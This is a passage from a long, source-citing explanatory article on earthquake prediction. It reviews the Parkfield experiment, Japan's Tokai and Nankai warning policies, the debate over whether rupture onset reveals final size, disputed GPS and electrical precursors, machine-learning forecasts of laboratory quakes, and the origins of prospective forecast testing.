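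The list of dates was also uncertain. Central California has no instrumental earthquake records from before 1898. Roeloffs and Langbein, in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, report that a later search of historical sources found two more possible Parkfield earthquakes, in 1877 and 1908. Adding them cuts the mean gap between earthquakes to 12.9 years and makes the sequence much less regular.

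A national evaluation council and its Californian counterpart accepted the forecast in 1985. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, they had never approved an earthquake prediction before.

### Instruments and alerts

USGS provided $1 million for instruments and California matched it. By late 1992, 21 networks at Parkfield were looking for signals before the earthquake, and ten more were waiting to record the earthquake itself. Six networks had thresholds that could trigger an alert:

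| Instruments | What they measured | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Seismometers | Earthquakes down to magnitude 1 | 40 sites |
| Borehole strainmeters | Stretching and squeezing of rock, to one part in a billion | 6 sites |
| Creepmeters | Slow slip at the surface, to 0.01 mm | 13 sites |
| Wells | Water level, to 1 mm | 10 sites |
| Magnetometers | Strength of the magnetic field | 7 sites |
| Laser distance meter | Distances across the fault, to 1 mm | 18 lines |

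Slow slip was the precursor researchers most hoped to find. Twelve days before the 1966 earthquake, visiting Japanese seismologists had noticed fresh cracks along the fault, and nine hours before it, an irrigation pipe crossing the fault had broken. Rock surfaces in laboratory experiments also creep before they slip suddenly. If the fault had begun to slide slowly before the 1966 earthquake, instruments might detect similar movement before the next one.

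The Parkfield programme had five alert levels. At the top three, scientists notified California's Office of Emergency Services. At level A, they told the office that the magnitude 6 earthquake had a 37% chance of striking within 72 hours. A single shock of magnitude 4.5 or more near the expected starting point was enough to trigger level A. If Parkfield earthquakes struck at random, the chance in any three days would be about 1 in 2,700, so the level A estimate was about 1,000 times higher. The designers said in advance that they expected a level A alert about once every 55 months and that about two in three would be false. This let others check how well the alarm performed, which had been impossible at Haicheng.

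Foreshocks of about magnitude 5 came before the 1934 and 1966 Parkfield earthquakes, but probably not before those of 1881, 1901 and 1922. An alarm that relied on such foreshocks would probably have warned of only two of the five earthquakes.

Most of the other instruments had no readings from before past Parkfield earthquakes, so researchers could only set thresholds that signals would rarely cross. This controls how often alarms sound, but it doesn't show that the signals are related to earthquakes.

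On October 20, 1992, a magnitude 4.7 shock triggered the first level A alert. No larger earthquake followed in the next 72 hours. That would happen 63% of the time even if the stated probability was correct, so seismologists learned very little about the alarm from this outcome. Roeloffs and Langbein also count four alerts at level B, 42 at C and 109 at D. One of the level B alerts came from creepmeters that recorded 5 millimeters of slip in 16 hours during rain.

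The monitoring was more informative about signals that researchers elsewhere had called precursors. The water level in a well on Middle Mountain changed several times a year, by up to 20 centimeters, as the fault nearby crept. None of these changes led to the magnitude 6 earthquake. Another team reported that small earthquakes had become rarer since 1986, interpreted this as a precursor, and predicted the main earthquake by March 1992. USGS staff then showed that the lull was an artifact of changes in how magnitudes were calculated for the earthquake catalog.

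The official window closed on December 31, 1992, without the expected earthquake. As of late 1993, seismologists' estimates of the chance of an earthquake before 1995 ranged from 9% to 30%, depending on which past earthquakes they counted and how regular they assumed the gaps to be.

### The earthquake of September 2004

The earthquake came on September 28, 2004, nearly 12 years after the window closed:

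| | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Date | About 1988, before 1993 | September 2004 |
| Magnitude | About 6 | 6.0 |
| Part of the fault | Between Middle Mountain and Gold Hill | The same |
| Starting point | Under Middle Mountain | Under Gold Hill |
| Direction of rupture | Southeast | Northwest |
| Magnitude 5 foreshock | Considered likely | None |

The location and direction come from Langbein, Borcherdt and colleagues (2005), in *Preliminary report on the 28 September 2004, M 6.0 Parkfield, California earthquake*.

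The instruments at Parkfield recorded nothing before the 2004 earthquake that would have justified a warning. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report no statistically significant precursor in data from wells and from strain, electric, magnetic and seismic sensors. Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field*, found no accelerating strain in the weeks to seconds before the earthquake. In the final seconds the strain was steady to about one part in 100 billion. They calculate that any slip that started the rupture was smaller than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake and less than 30 meters across. This is strong evidence that the large slow slip researchers had hoped to find did not precede this earthquake, though a larger fault might behave differently.

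Researchers did find possible signals, but only after the earthquake. *Possible deep fault slip preceding the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2009) infers from faint underground tremor that the fault was slipping at depth beforehand, though without an obvious short-term precursor. In *Microseismicity data forecast rupture area*, Schorlemmer and Wiemer (2005) argue that the sizes of tiny earthquakes over previous decades had outlined the area that broke. This second finding concerns a stretch of fault that researchers were already monitoring.

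The forecast deserves only a little credit for getting the place and size right, because a list of past earthquakes was enough to suggest that another magnitude 6 would eventually happen there. Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that an earthquake matching the general description was reasonably likely by chance, and that the 1985 prediction was too vague in several respects to count as a prediction.

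Two other simple models of recurrence also failed. In the first, an earthquake is due once the fault has built up as much strain as it released in the last one, which by most estimates happened at Parkfield long before 2004. In the second, a longer wait leads to a larger earthquake, so 38 years of strain should have produced one well above magnitude 6. Jackson and Kagan report that the original characteristic earthquake model has failed comprehensive tests elsewhere too. Newer versions let neighboring stretches of fault interact and allow for more uncertainty, which also makes them harder to prove wrong.

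The experiment was very successful at recording an earthquake. Harris and Arrowsmith call the 2004 event the best recorded earthquake up to that time. One station measured an acceleration more than twice that of gravity, among the highest ever recorded, and the shaking varied greatly between sites close to the fault. Engineers need such measurements to decide how strong buildings should be. The fault also kept slipping quietly afterwards, by about as much as it had slipped in the earthquake itself. Officials had also adapted the alert plan for the Long Valley volcanic area and for earthquakes in southern California before they had fully used it at Parkfield.

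### The Tokai law

The Philippine Sea Plate slides under Japan along the Nankai Trough, south of the country. In 1854 a great earthquake there ruptured the plate boundary as far as Suruga Bay, in Shizuoka Prefecture. The next one, in 1944, seemed to stop short of the bay. In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi argued that the unbroken part was still under critical strain and could produce a great earthquake of its own. According to Matsumura's *Gap Between Research and Implementation*, this simple argument persuaded the government to act, and a special law followed in 1978.

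The law depended on a short-term warning. On the day before the 1944 earthquake, surveyors near the city of Kakegawa had measured an unexpected tilt of the ground. Seismologists interpreted it as pre-slip, meaning that part of the fault had started to slide slowly before the rest broke. If the next earthquake began in the same way, strainmeters might detect it in time. An outline on Japanese Law Translation, a government website, and Matsumura's account together give the procedure:

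1. Strainmeters detect an abnormal change.
2. The Japan Meteorological Agency convenes a panel of experts, which judges whether an earthquake is imminent.
3. The agency's director-general reports to the prime minister.
4. After a cabinet meeting, the prime minister declares an alert.
5. Local governments, hospitals, railways, department stores and others carry out plans that they prepared in advance.

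In 2004 the agency changed its rules for convening the panel. It dropped unusual patterns of small earthquakes as grounds for a meeting because experts could disagree about what they meant. Two strainmeters in different places now had to show an anomaly at the same time. Simulations suggested that pre-slip would leave less time than expected, so the agency also lowered the detection threshold to a tenth of its earlier value.

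The evidence for pre-slip was weak. One seismologist argued in 2004 that surveying errors could explain the tilt at Kakegawa. Others calculated that about 2 meters of slip on a deeper part of the fault could have caused the tilt, so pre-slip remained possible. But as Matsumura wrote in 2010, sensitive modern networks had never detected pre-slip shortly before a large earthquake. Researchers had confirmed it only in laboratories and simulations.

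A fault can also slip slowly without an earthquake following. From about 2000 to 2005, GPS stations showed the plate boundary slipping under Lake Hamana, at the edge of the expected source area. It moved about 25 centimeters, releasing roughly ten years' worth of plate motion, and then almost stopped. Old tilt and tide records suggested that similar episodes had happened about every ten years. The experts would therefore have to distinguish pre-slip from routine slow slip while it was happening, without ever having seen a confirmed example of pre-slip.

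The long-term forecast had the same weakness as Parkfield's. An official calculation gave an 87% chance of a Tokai earthquake in the 30 years from 2009, although the committee that published it labeled it a reference value only. The calculation used a mean of 118.8 years for the three gaps between earthquakes in 1498, 1605, 1707 and 1854. It was unclear whether the two oldest had reached Suruga Bay, and there was no record of a Tokai earthquake happening separately from those farther west. Matsumura concluded only that the repeat time was between 100 and 200 years.

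### Earthquakes elsewhere and the change of policy

While officials prepared for Tokai, the large earthquakes struck elsewhere. One in Kobe killed more than 6,000 people in 1995. In 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off the northeast coast caused a devastating tsunami, and in April 2016 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake hit Kumamoto, in the southwest. The Tokai alarm didn't miss these earthquakes, since it covered only one area, but they showed the risk of concentrating on a single stretch of fault. California had the same problem. While researchers were watching Parkfield, two earthquakes of about magnitude 7 struck nearer to major population centers, in areas with fewer instruments.

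When a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Suruga Bay in August 2009, many residents thought the Tokai earthquake had finally come. They soon learned that it hadn't, and then worried that this one was a precursor. Seismologists couldn't give them a satisfactory answer.

In 2016 the government planned to extend the 1978 law to the whole Nankai Trough. A Japan Times editorial (2016) objected that the law's assumption of short-term prediction had no scientific basis. The government changed course the next year. Kamaya (2019), in *New Information which will be issued for coming Nankai Trough Earthquake*, reports that an official committee concluded in August 2017 that an earthquake's time, place and size were difficult to predict with high certainty. That November, the Japan Meteorological Agency replaced its Tokai information with advisories for the whole trough. Ohtani and Tanihara (2023), in *Study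 on the Basic Framework of the Operation*, describe this as a change from a "deterministic" program to "uncertain" information.

The agency now considers issuing an advisory when a large earthquake or an unusual slow slip occurs in the area. If about half of the expected source area has ruptured, people evacuate for about a week in case the other half ruptures too. After a smaller rupture or a slow slip, officials ask them only to check their usual preparations.

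In 1854 the western part of the trough broke one day after the eastern part, so a week's evacuation would have covered the second earthquake, but after the 1944 earthquake the next one came two years later. Kamaya acknowledges that seismologists can't determine when the danger has passed, and explains that officials based the one-week limit on how long residents would put up with the disruption.

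The agency issued its first advisory in August 2024, and at least one beach in Wakayama Prefecture closed. No great earthquake occurred that week. The government decided to expand its guidelines because people in various regions had been unsure what to do, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025).

The Tokai program's most useful result was probably ordinary preparation, which helps whether or not a warning comes. PreventionWeb's *Despite risk from the 'Big One'* reports that Shizuoka spent ¥2.4 trillion between 1979 and 2017 on measures such as strengthening schools and hospitals and preventing mudslides. The prefecture also set stricter building standards than national law required. About a third of its residents took part in the annual earthquake drill in fiscal 2017, compared with 3.3% nationally.

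Seismologists also learned a lot about the plate boundary, partly from national networks. They found faint tremors below the locked part of the fault, along with small slow slips that last several days and recur about every six months.

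## Whether a large earthquake begins differently from a small one

The plans for Parkfield and Tokai were based on the assumption that a fault does something unusual before a large earthquake. Many seismologists doubt this and think a large earthquake starts exactly as a small one does, then happens to keep growing. If so, even perfect measurements of the start would not show how large the earthquake would become.

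### The cascade argument

In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), Geller, Jackson and colleagues argue that any small earthquake has some chance of cascading into a large one. When a patch of fault slips, it adds stress to the neighboring rock, which may slip too. The rupture spreads until it reaches rock that does not slip. How far it spreads depends on fine details of stress and strength throughout a large volume of rock, most of it far from the starting point. Nobody can measure those details kilometers underground, and no existing theory could turn them into a prediction.

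They describe the Earth as in a state of self-organized criticality, in which slow loading keeps a system so close to failure that a tiny disturbance can set off a response of almost any size. The textbook example is a sandpile built one grain at a time. Most grains settle or start a small slide, and occasionally one starts an avalanche, even though that grain is no different from the others.

Their main evidence is the Gutenberg–Richter law, which holds from about magnitude 0 up to all but the largest earthquakes. A simple model shows the connection. Suppose that a rupture of any size has a one-in-ten chance of growing by another unit of magnitude, however it started. Of all the ruptures that reach magnitude 2, one in ten will then reach magnitude 3, one in 100 will reach magnitude 4, and so on. This is the Gutenberg–Richter law with b equal to 1. In general, for a rupture that has already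 reached magnitude M:

chance of growing by at least x more units = 10^(−bx)

In this model, only the rupture's current size helps predict its final size. A rupture that has reached magnitude 2 has a 1-in-100,000 chance of growing to magnitude 7. At magnitude 6 the chance is 1 in 10, but the ground is already shaking by then.

The law doesn't prove that earthquakes work this way. The totals would look the same if faults consisted of separate patches that always broke completely, with ten times as many patches for each step down in magnitude, and then the size of each earthquake would be settled in advance. *Are Earthquakes Predictable?* gives a better argument. Small earthquakes occur throughout any seismic zone, so the conditions for starting an earthquake must exist almost everywhere, and a large one probably needs no special preparation.

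Geller and colleagues also point to the record of past attempts. A group of prediction researchers once invited nominations for the best precursors. Each nomination had to define the anomaly precisely, show it at more than one station and disclose negative results. None of the 31 nominations met all the criteria, but the group put three on a preliminary list, including one that a single station had recorded before a single earthquake. Geller and colleagues reason that each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. That reasoning is fair for another study of radon or well water, but less so for an instrument that measures something new.

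### The case for preparation

The seismologist Max Wyss was one of those who objected. In *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, he expects that at least some earthquakes will prove predictable. He compares Geller and colleagues to the experts who said that Columbus could not reach India by sailing west, but the comparison is weak because Columbus never reached India.

A more substantial case comes from preparation-zone models. In these, the rock around a fault cracks and softens before an earthquake, which slightly deforms the crust for a long way around. Dobrovolsky, Zubkov and Miachkin (1979), in *Estimation of the size of earthquake preparation zones*, calculated how far away the deformation should still reach one part in 100 million, about as much as the tides cause:

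R = 10^(0.43M) kilometers

R is the radius of the zone and M is the magnitude of the coming earthquake. The radius is about 140 kilometers for magnitude 5, 1,000 kilometers for magnitude 7 and 3,000 kilometers for magnitude 8.1.

Some Chinese seismologists do report anomalies at such distances. Zhang and Zhang (2016), in *Discussion on scientific and practical problems of feasibility of earthquake prediction*, review ten large Chinese earthquakes from 1966 to 2001. Before the last of these, a magnitude 8.1 earthquake in Qinghai, the anomalies extended over nearly 3,000 kilometers. Before the 1976 Songpan earthquake, strange events such as odd animal behavior surged and faded three times in three months. Zhang and Zhang count Songpan as a partly successful prediction. They conclude that precursors exist and are very complex, and that prediction is possible once scientists have studied them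 enough.

But the formula takes the final magnitude as an input, so it assumes that an earthquake's size is settled before it begins. The zones are also so large that almost any odd reading will fall inside one. The zone for a magnitude 7 earthquake is about a third the size of China. And if precursors are complex enough to differ each time, seismologists can't learn from past cases what to look for next.

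*Earthquakes Have Preparatory Stage Years Before Rupture* (Tsai, 2023) highlights some more specific evidence of preparation. Before the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake in California, small earthquakes nearby had begun to follow the tides more closely, which suggests that the fault had become more sensitive to small changes in stress. This evidence comes from one earthquake, and researchers found the pattern afterwards.

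According to Nautilus, a team led by Fenglin Niu reported in 2008 that seismic waves at Parkfield had slowed hours before two small earthquakes. Niu had used a buried transmitter only a few meters from the receiver. David Schaff then looked for a similar change before the magnitude 6 earthquake there in 2004, using faint background vibrations recorded by 13 nearby seismometers, and found nothing significant. But he could measure wave speeds only day by day, so he could easily have missed a change that lasted a few hours.

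### The first seconds

Even if a fault prepares for an earthquake, the preparation might be the same for small and large ones. Seismologists can more easily test whether the first seconds of a rupture reveal its final size, because they have thousands of recordings. The answer matters for early-warning systems, which have to estimate the size of an earthquake while it is still growing.

The studies are easier to judge with typical rupture durations in mind. These grow about threefold with each unit of magnitude:

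| Magnitude | Typical duration of the rupture |
|---|---|
| 4 | Half a second |
| 5 | 1½ seconds |
| 6 | 5 seconds |
| 7 | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 50 seconds |
| 9 | 2½ minutes |

In *The deterministic nature of earthquake rupture*, Olson and Allen (2005) studied 71 earthquakes of magnitude 3 to 8.3. They measured the predominant period, or how long the ground took to swing back and forth once, in the first four seconds of the P wave. Larger earthquakes had longer periods, and they inferred that an earthquake's final size is partly determined within the first few seconds.

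But four seconds is long enough to record the whole of a magnitude 5 earthquake and most of a magnitude 6, so a relationship among the smaller earthquakes doesn't show that anyone can predict an earthquake's final size before the rupture ends. The real test is whether the relationship holds above magnitude 6. Rydelek and Horiuchi (2006) looked for it there, using records from a dense Japanese network, and did not find it. Olson and Allen (2006) defended their own result in *Is earthquake rupture deterministic?*. *Early Parameters of Seismograms*, a later attempt to settle the question, still calls it controversial.

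Larger studies have mostly contradicted them. According to EARTH Magazine's *Initial earthquake behavior does not predict outcome*, Men-Andrin Meier's team compared more than 3,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 8 and could not meaningfully distinguish small from large ones in the first few seconds. The team used only instruments within 25 kilometers of the epicenter, where the first waves are clearest. Diego Melgar, a seismologist who was not on the team, called the study a nail in the coffin for the deterministic model.

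The study had few recordings of the very largest earthquakes, which usually happen offshore. Meier, Ampuero and Heaton (2017) covered these in *The hidden simplicity of subduction megathrust earthquakes*, using earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above where one plate slides under another. In a typical rupture, the rate of energy release rose steadily to a peak and then fell, forming a rough triangle when plotted against time. Larger earthquakes had larger triangles, but the early part of the slope was about the same. Meier and his colleagues concluded that the onset can't be used to predict the magnitude.

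The most direct comparison is in Ide (2019), *Frequent observations of identical onsets of large and small earthquakes*. Ide matched earthquakes above magnitude 4.5 off northern Japan with ones below magnitude 4 that had started in almost the same place, and found many pairs whose first waves were nearly identical. Even one such pair shows that earthquakes with no detectable difference at the start can reach different sizes. But most of Ide's larger earthquakes were moderate, so the study is weaker evidence about earthquakes of magnitude 8 or 9.

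Melgar and Hayes (2019) later found a sign of size somewhat further into the rupture, using GPS data from 12 major earthquakes. Lab Manager's *Scientists Find Telling Early Moment That Indicates a Coming Megaquake* reports that the way ground movement accelerated between about 10 and 20 seconds indicated the final magnitude. A magnitude 7 rupture is typically over or nearly over by then, but a magnitude 9 has more than two minutes left. Marine Denolle's team has also estimated final magnitudes 10 to 15 seconds sooner than the best existing methods, according to PreventionWeb. That might be enough time to leave a building or stop traffic.

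This fits a modified cascade model, in which the first moments of a rupture give little or no indication of its final size, but a rupture that has grown large and is still accelerating will probably grow further.

### The GPS signal of 2023

Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, geophysicists in France, made the most prominent recent claim of a precursor in the hours before rupture. They published it in *Science* in 2023 and answered their critics in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (2024). They reasoned that slow slip before an earthquake might be too weak to see in any one record but visible in the sum of thousands.

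They collected 3,026 GPS records from before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Each record gave the position of a station within 500 kilometers of the epicenter, every five minutes for 48 hours. They then calculated how each station would move if the fault began to slip at the earthquake's starting point, in the direction in which it later broke, and added up the agreement:

S(t) = Σ (u · g) / σ²

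Here u is a station's measured movement at time t, g is its expected movement, and σ is the noise in its record. The product u · g is positive when the station moves in the expected direction and negative when it moves the opposite way. If the movements are random, the products mostly cancel out.

The sum went up and down without a pattern for 46 hours, then climbed in the last two. Its average over the final 1 hour and 50 minutes was 1.82 times the highest average over any earlier period of the same length. When Bletery and Nocquet repeated the calculation 100,000 times with records from random dates, only 0.3% of the results had a ratio that high. The averaged curve had also risen for 23 steps in a row, and only 0.03% of the random results matched both the ratio and the run of increases. If slow slip caused the climb, the average amount was about the same as in a magnitude 6.3 earthquake,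 but without shaking.

Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon reanalyzed the data, using the data and code that the researchers had published. *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* (Owen, 2023) reports that the rise disappeared when they estimated and subtracted the apparent movement shared by the GPS stations. Stations in a region share some errors, for instance because signals from the same satellites pass through the same atmosphere. If a whole network appears to drift in the expected direction, adding up measurements from hundreds of its stations strengthens the error.

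This kind of error was more likely than the number of earthquakes made it seem. Some earthquakes had far more nearby stations than others, so three of the 90 accounted for about 40% of the weight in the sum. Without those three, the signal became much weaker.

Bletery and Nocquet confirmed that the correction removes the signal, and found that the shared movement alone produces a similar rise. But they argued that the correction could also erase real slip, because it removed an artificial slip signal they had added to real noise from the day before each earthquake. This was a reasonable test, but with noise from other periods, the correction usually made the artificial signal easier to see. They showed that the correction can erase real slip, but not that it did so in this case.

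In their other, more interesting tests, the signal was strongest when they assumed the true location of each earthquake. It weakened when they moved the assumed location or turned the assumed direction of slip by more than 30 degrees. It isn't obvious why shared noise would cause either effect.

They then shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded the same earthquake. Shuffling should disrupt a signal from fault slip, which depends on each station's location, but preserve noise shared by the stations. The ratio still had a median of 1.23, which they acknowledge suggests that a significant part of the signal may be noise. In 6.5% of the shuffles, the ratio was at least as high as with the correct stations, over 200 times the 0.03% that made the original claim striking. This test is also more relevant to Bradley and Hubbard's objection.

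Adding newer earthquakes brought the total to 109 and raised the ratio to 2.1, which supports the claim. But the curve now dipped in the last few minutes, and Bletery and Nocquet concluded that counting consecutive rises was probably a poor measure.

They had also singled out the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, where an oscillation seemed to accompany the rise, but they withdrew that interpretation after finding that the oscillation was not unusual. The Earthquake Research Institute, University of Tokyo (2025), reports that Hirose and colleagues later got clearer evidence about Tohoku by applying the same summing method to independent measurements of ground tilt, which showed no acceleration. The GPS data had implied slip equivalent to magnitude 6.9 in the last two hours before the earthquake. The tilt data would have revealed any slip above magnitude 6.4, which is less than a fifth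 as much.

The most worrying result for the claim comes from the magnitude 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake, which struck Turkey in February 2023. In *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 24 stations near the earthquake and found a clear precursor. The ratio was 3.67, far above any of the values for 192 fake earthquakes at random times. The signal was strongest at the true starting point and survived the correction for shared noise.

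Wang and colleagues then traced the apparent precursor to the GPS processing. The software normally processes each day separately, which can leave a small jump at midnight Universal Time. The earthquake had struck at 1:17 a.m., and two of the most heavily weighted stations had such jumps. The apparent precursor disappeared when the team processed the days together.

Most of the earthquakes in the global sample did not strike just after midnight, so the midnight error doesn't explain the whole signal. But it shows that an error can produce a signal at the right time and place, which weakens Bletery and Nocquet's best remaining argument. Shared noise now seems more likely than real slip, although a small amount of real slip remains possible.

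Even a real signal would not be enough to warn of an earthquake. *precursory signal*, a summary page about the research, states that the signal can't be used for prediction. The calculation requires the time, place and slip direction of the earthquake, and the signal is visible only in the combined data. If better instruments could detect it at a single fault, with false alarms in just 0.03% of two-hour periods, a fault that has a large earthquake once a century would still produce about 130 false alarms for each large earthquake.

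### Earthquakes in the laboratory

Researchers can predict small artificial earthquakes rather well. In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes*, Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2017) used a machine that pushes a block between two others, with a layer of grains on each side to act as a fault. The block sticks, then slips, every several seconds. They trained a model on the faint sounds from the grains. The model estimated the time until the next slip from about two seconds of sound, without being told when the last slip had happened.

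Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the remaining time, while a forecast based only on the average interval explained about 30%. The most useful feature was the variance of the sound, roughly its loudness, which changed steadily as the fault approached failure. Earlier researchers had dismissed much of this sound as noise.

*Laboratory earthquake forecasting* (Johnson, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition on similar data that drew more than 4,500 teams. Some of the winning methods relied on comparing the overall statistics of the test data with those of the training data and adjusting for the difference. No one can do this on a real fault, because the test data hasn't been recorded yet.

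The laboratory also makes the problem easier in ways that matter more than the choice of model. The sensors are centimeters from the fault, and the fault goes through many cycles in a single experiment, so the model can learn from dozens of failures and be tested on the next few. By contrast, each stretch of the San Andreas Fault has at most a few large earthquakes in the written record, and hardly any of them had instruments nearby. Much of the laboratory fault also slips each time, so the model has little need to predict whether a small slip will become a large one, which is the hard part according to the cascade argument.

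A failed earthquake prediction is a warning about applying such results to real faults. In the 1970s Brian Brady of the US Bureau of Mines developed a theory of rock failure that was supposed to work at any scale. According to Nautilus, Brady used a mathematical model to predict a magnitude 9.9 earthquake near Lima, Peru, in 1981, but the earthquake did not happen.

The newer methods have worked best on natural faults that behave like laboratory faults. Researchers have used them to track slow slip, which recurs fairly regularly in some places. Johnson, Wang and Johnson (2025), in *Automatic speech recognition predicts contemporaneous earthquake fault displacement*, adapted a speech-recognition model to seismic recordings of the 2018 crater collapse at Kīlauea, in Hawaii. The collapse produced dozens of moderate earthquakes over a few months. The model estimated the ground's movement at the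 time of the recording very well, but it showed only hints of an ability to predict movement in the near future, and those results were not robust.

A fault's vibrations contain information about its current state, both in nature and in the laboratory. That information isn't yet enough to forecast earthquakes, even at Kīlauea, where they came almost daily. Bletery and Nocquet note that the slow slip before failure lasts only about a microsecond in experiments, though it could last much longer on uneven natural faults.

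### Calls to try again

Michael Ioffe, a company chief executive, argues in Works in Progress that better AI justifies a new earthquake prediction program. He proposes a central laboratory that would pool data, pay for new sensors and train a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) on the results. Ioffe estimates the cost at $25 million to $50 million and sees a reasonable chance of a major breakthrough in three to five years. US federal spending on prediction research, broadly defined, has been about $10 million a year.

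More sensors would be useful in any case. California has only about a thousand seismometers, or one for every 15 miles of fault, and telecom companies' unused optical cables could serve as many more. But Ioffe's argument relies on the success of such models in other chaotic systems, and weather, the obvious example, provides new data every day. The Cascadia fault, off the Pacific Northwest, by contrast, last had a great earthquake in 1700, so no model can learn from recordings of what preceded it. A model trained on small earthquakes instead will help only if large ones begin differently.

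New sensors can also pick up new kinds of noise. QuakeFinder, a private network of 165 stations, mostly in California, looks for magnetic pulses before earthquakes. Its founder told Nautilus in 2016 that distinctive pulses had preceded several of the seven medium to large earthquakes it had recorded. *Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor* found no increase in pulses before the 2010 Alum Rock earthquake in California. The pulses were most common during the hours when people are most active, which suggests they came from local human activity.

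The most encouraging result so far comes from a trial in China, where a program from the University of Texas at Austin beat 600 other designs. It issued weekly forecasts for 30 weeks, before anyone knew the outcomes. According to UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials*, it correctly predicted 14 earthquakes, missed one and gave eight false warnings.

This is much better evidence than a search through old records, but with 600 entries, the winner probably had some luck. A prediction counted as correct if the earthquake struck within about 200 miles, an area larger than Italy, and parts of China often have moderate earthquakes. The university's announcement does not report how many of the 14 a simple forecast based on past earthquakes would also have predicted.

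## How earthquake forecasts came to be tested in advance

Seismologists learned to compare predictions with simple forecasts partly through a long argument over earthquake prediction in Greece. In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, reported that faint electrical signals in the ground came before earthquakes. Their method is called VAN, after their initials. Electrodes pick up the signals, which might come from crystals in rock under growing pressure. The group estimates the coming earthquake's size from the signal's strength, and its location partly from which station recorded the signal.

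### What counts as a hit

The VAN group had never settled how close in time and place an earthquake had to be for a prediction to succeed. Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, scored the same 29 predictions under several of the rules that the group had used:

| Longest wait | Within 30 km | Within 120 km |
|---|---|---|
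| 11 days | 1 correct | 20 correct |
| 22 days | 4 correct | 28 correct |

A score of 28 out of 29 was easy to reach under these rules, because 547 earthquakes qualified as targets in less than three years, or about one every two days. Twenty of the 29 predictions also named two alternative places and magnitudes, and counted as successes if either alternative matched an earthquake. Mulargia and Gasperini concluded that chance could explain the successes under every rule they tried.

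The VAN group objected to how others had tested its method and proposed more specific rules. Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, applied these rules and found that VAN had predicted 7 of 36 earthquakes, against about 3.3 expected by chance. Chance alone would do that well only 3.6% of the time, but the group had adjusted the rules after seeing the outcomes. Kagan also tested a crude rule that used no electrical measurements and simply declared an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. It also predicted seven earthquakes, with only 2.2 expected by chance. Kagan had tuned two settings to get this result, so the comparison was not entirely fair to VAN.

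*Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog* defends the method, reporting that 67.9% of the predictions from the same period succeeded, compared with an average of 37.2% for random draws from past earthquakes. Researchers reached opposite conclusions from the same short list of predictions because they used different rules and different definitions of chance.

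The VAN group now publishes its signals for the strongest expected earthquakes in advance, which is an improvement. *Recent Advances on the VAN Method* (Sarlis, Skordas and Varotsos, 2025) reports five signals between January 2022 and August 2025. It counts two as hits and three as false alarms, and gives a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. To calculate these rates, it divides the period into half-years and counts each of eight stations separately, which makes 64 slots, 62 of them without a strong earthquake. The false-alarm rate is low because it is the three false alarms divided by those 62 slots, not by the five signals.

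They also allow up to six months between a signal and its earthquake. With alarms that long, at least one was active somewhere in Greece for about 54% of the study period, so two earthquakes at random times would both fall within an alarm about 29% of the time. Requiring the location to match should make lucky hits rarer, but one of the two hits lay outside the area its station was supposed to cover, and Sarlis and colleagues propose enlarging that area.

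### Acceleration that anyone could find

Another popular precursor needed only a list of past earthquakes. According to the accelerating moment release hypothesis, small and moderate earthquakes release energy faster and faster before a large one. In 1998 Bowman and colleagues reported this pattern before all eight Californian earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more since 1950. They added up the square roots of the earthquakes' energies and fitted a curve:

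running total = A + B(T − t)ᵐ

T is the date of the large earthquake and t is the current date. With B negative and m between 0 and 1, the curve steepens as t approaches T. The pattern counted as acceleration if the curve's typical error was at most 70% of a straight line's.

But the earlier researchers had chosen the area and starting date separately for each earthquake. Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008), in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*, imitated this search by trying 50 radii and every possible starting year from 1950, which gives about 2,100 combinations for an earthquake in 1992. They then searched for the opposite pattern, a slowdown, and found one before each of the eight earthquakes.

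Next they ran the search on simulated earthquake lists that contained no real precursor. When the simulated earthquakes struck at random times, California showed significantly more acceleration than the simulations. When they clustered as real earthquakes do, the difference was no longer significant. A large earthquake is more likely when small ones are already frequent, because any of them might trigger it. Activity can therefore seem to build up before a large earthquake without any special process leading up to it.

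Larger earthquakes also seemed to have larger and longer build-ups, a scaling law rather like the one for wave speeds in the 1970s. But Bowman and colleagues had generally counted only earthquakes within two magnitude units of the large one. Those are rarer when the large one is larger, so they had to search a wider area and more years to find enough. When Hardebeck and colleagues counted everything above magnitude 4 instead, the scaling disappeared. In *Artificial seismic acceleration*, Felzer, Page and Michael (2015) raised a similar objection to a later claim about accelerating foreshocks, explaining the acceleration by ordinary triggering.

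### Forecasts lodged before the earthquakes

In 2000 researchers in California formed a group called Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) to make such arguments easier to settle. *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*, by Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, describes the rules. Each team had to submit its forecast before January 1, 2006, and the test ran for five years. Each forecast was a table that divided California and its surroundings into cells about 10 kilometers across, and magnitudes from 4.95 up into steps of 0.1. For every combination of cell and magnitude step, it gave the expected number of earthquakes. Everyone agreed beforehand on the area, the period, the official earthquake list and the scoring.

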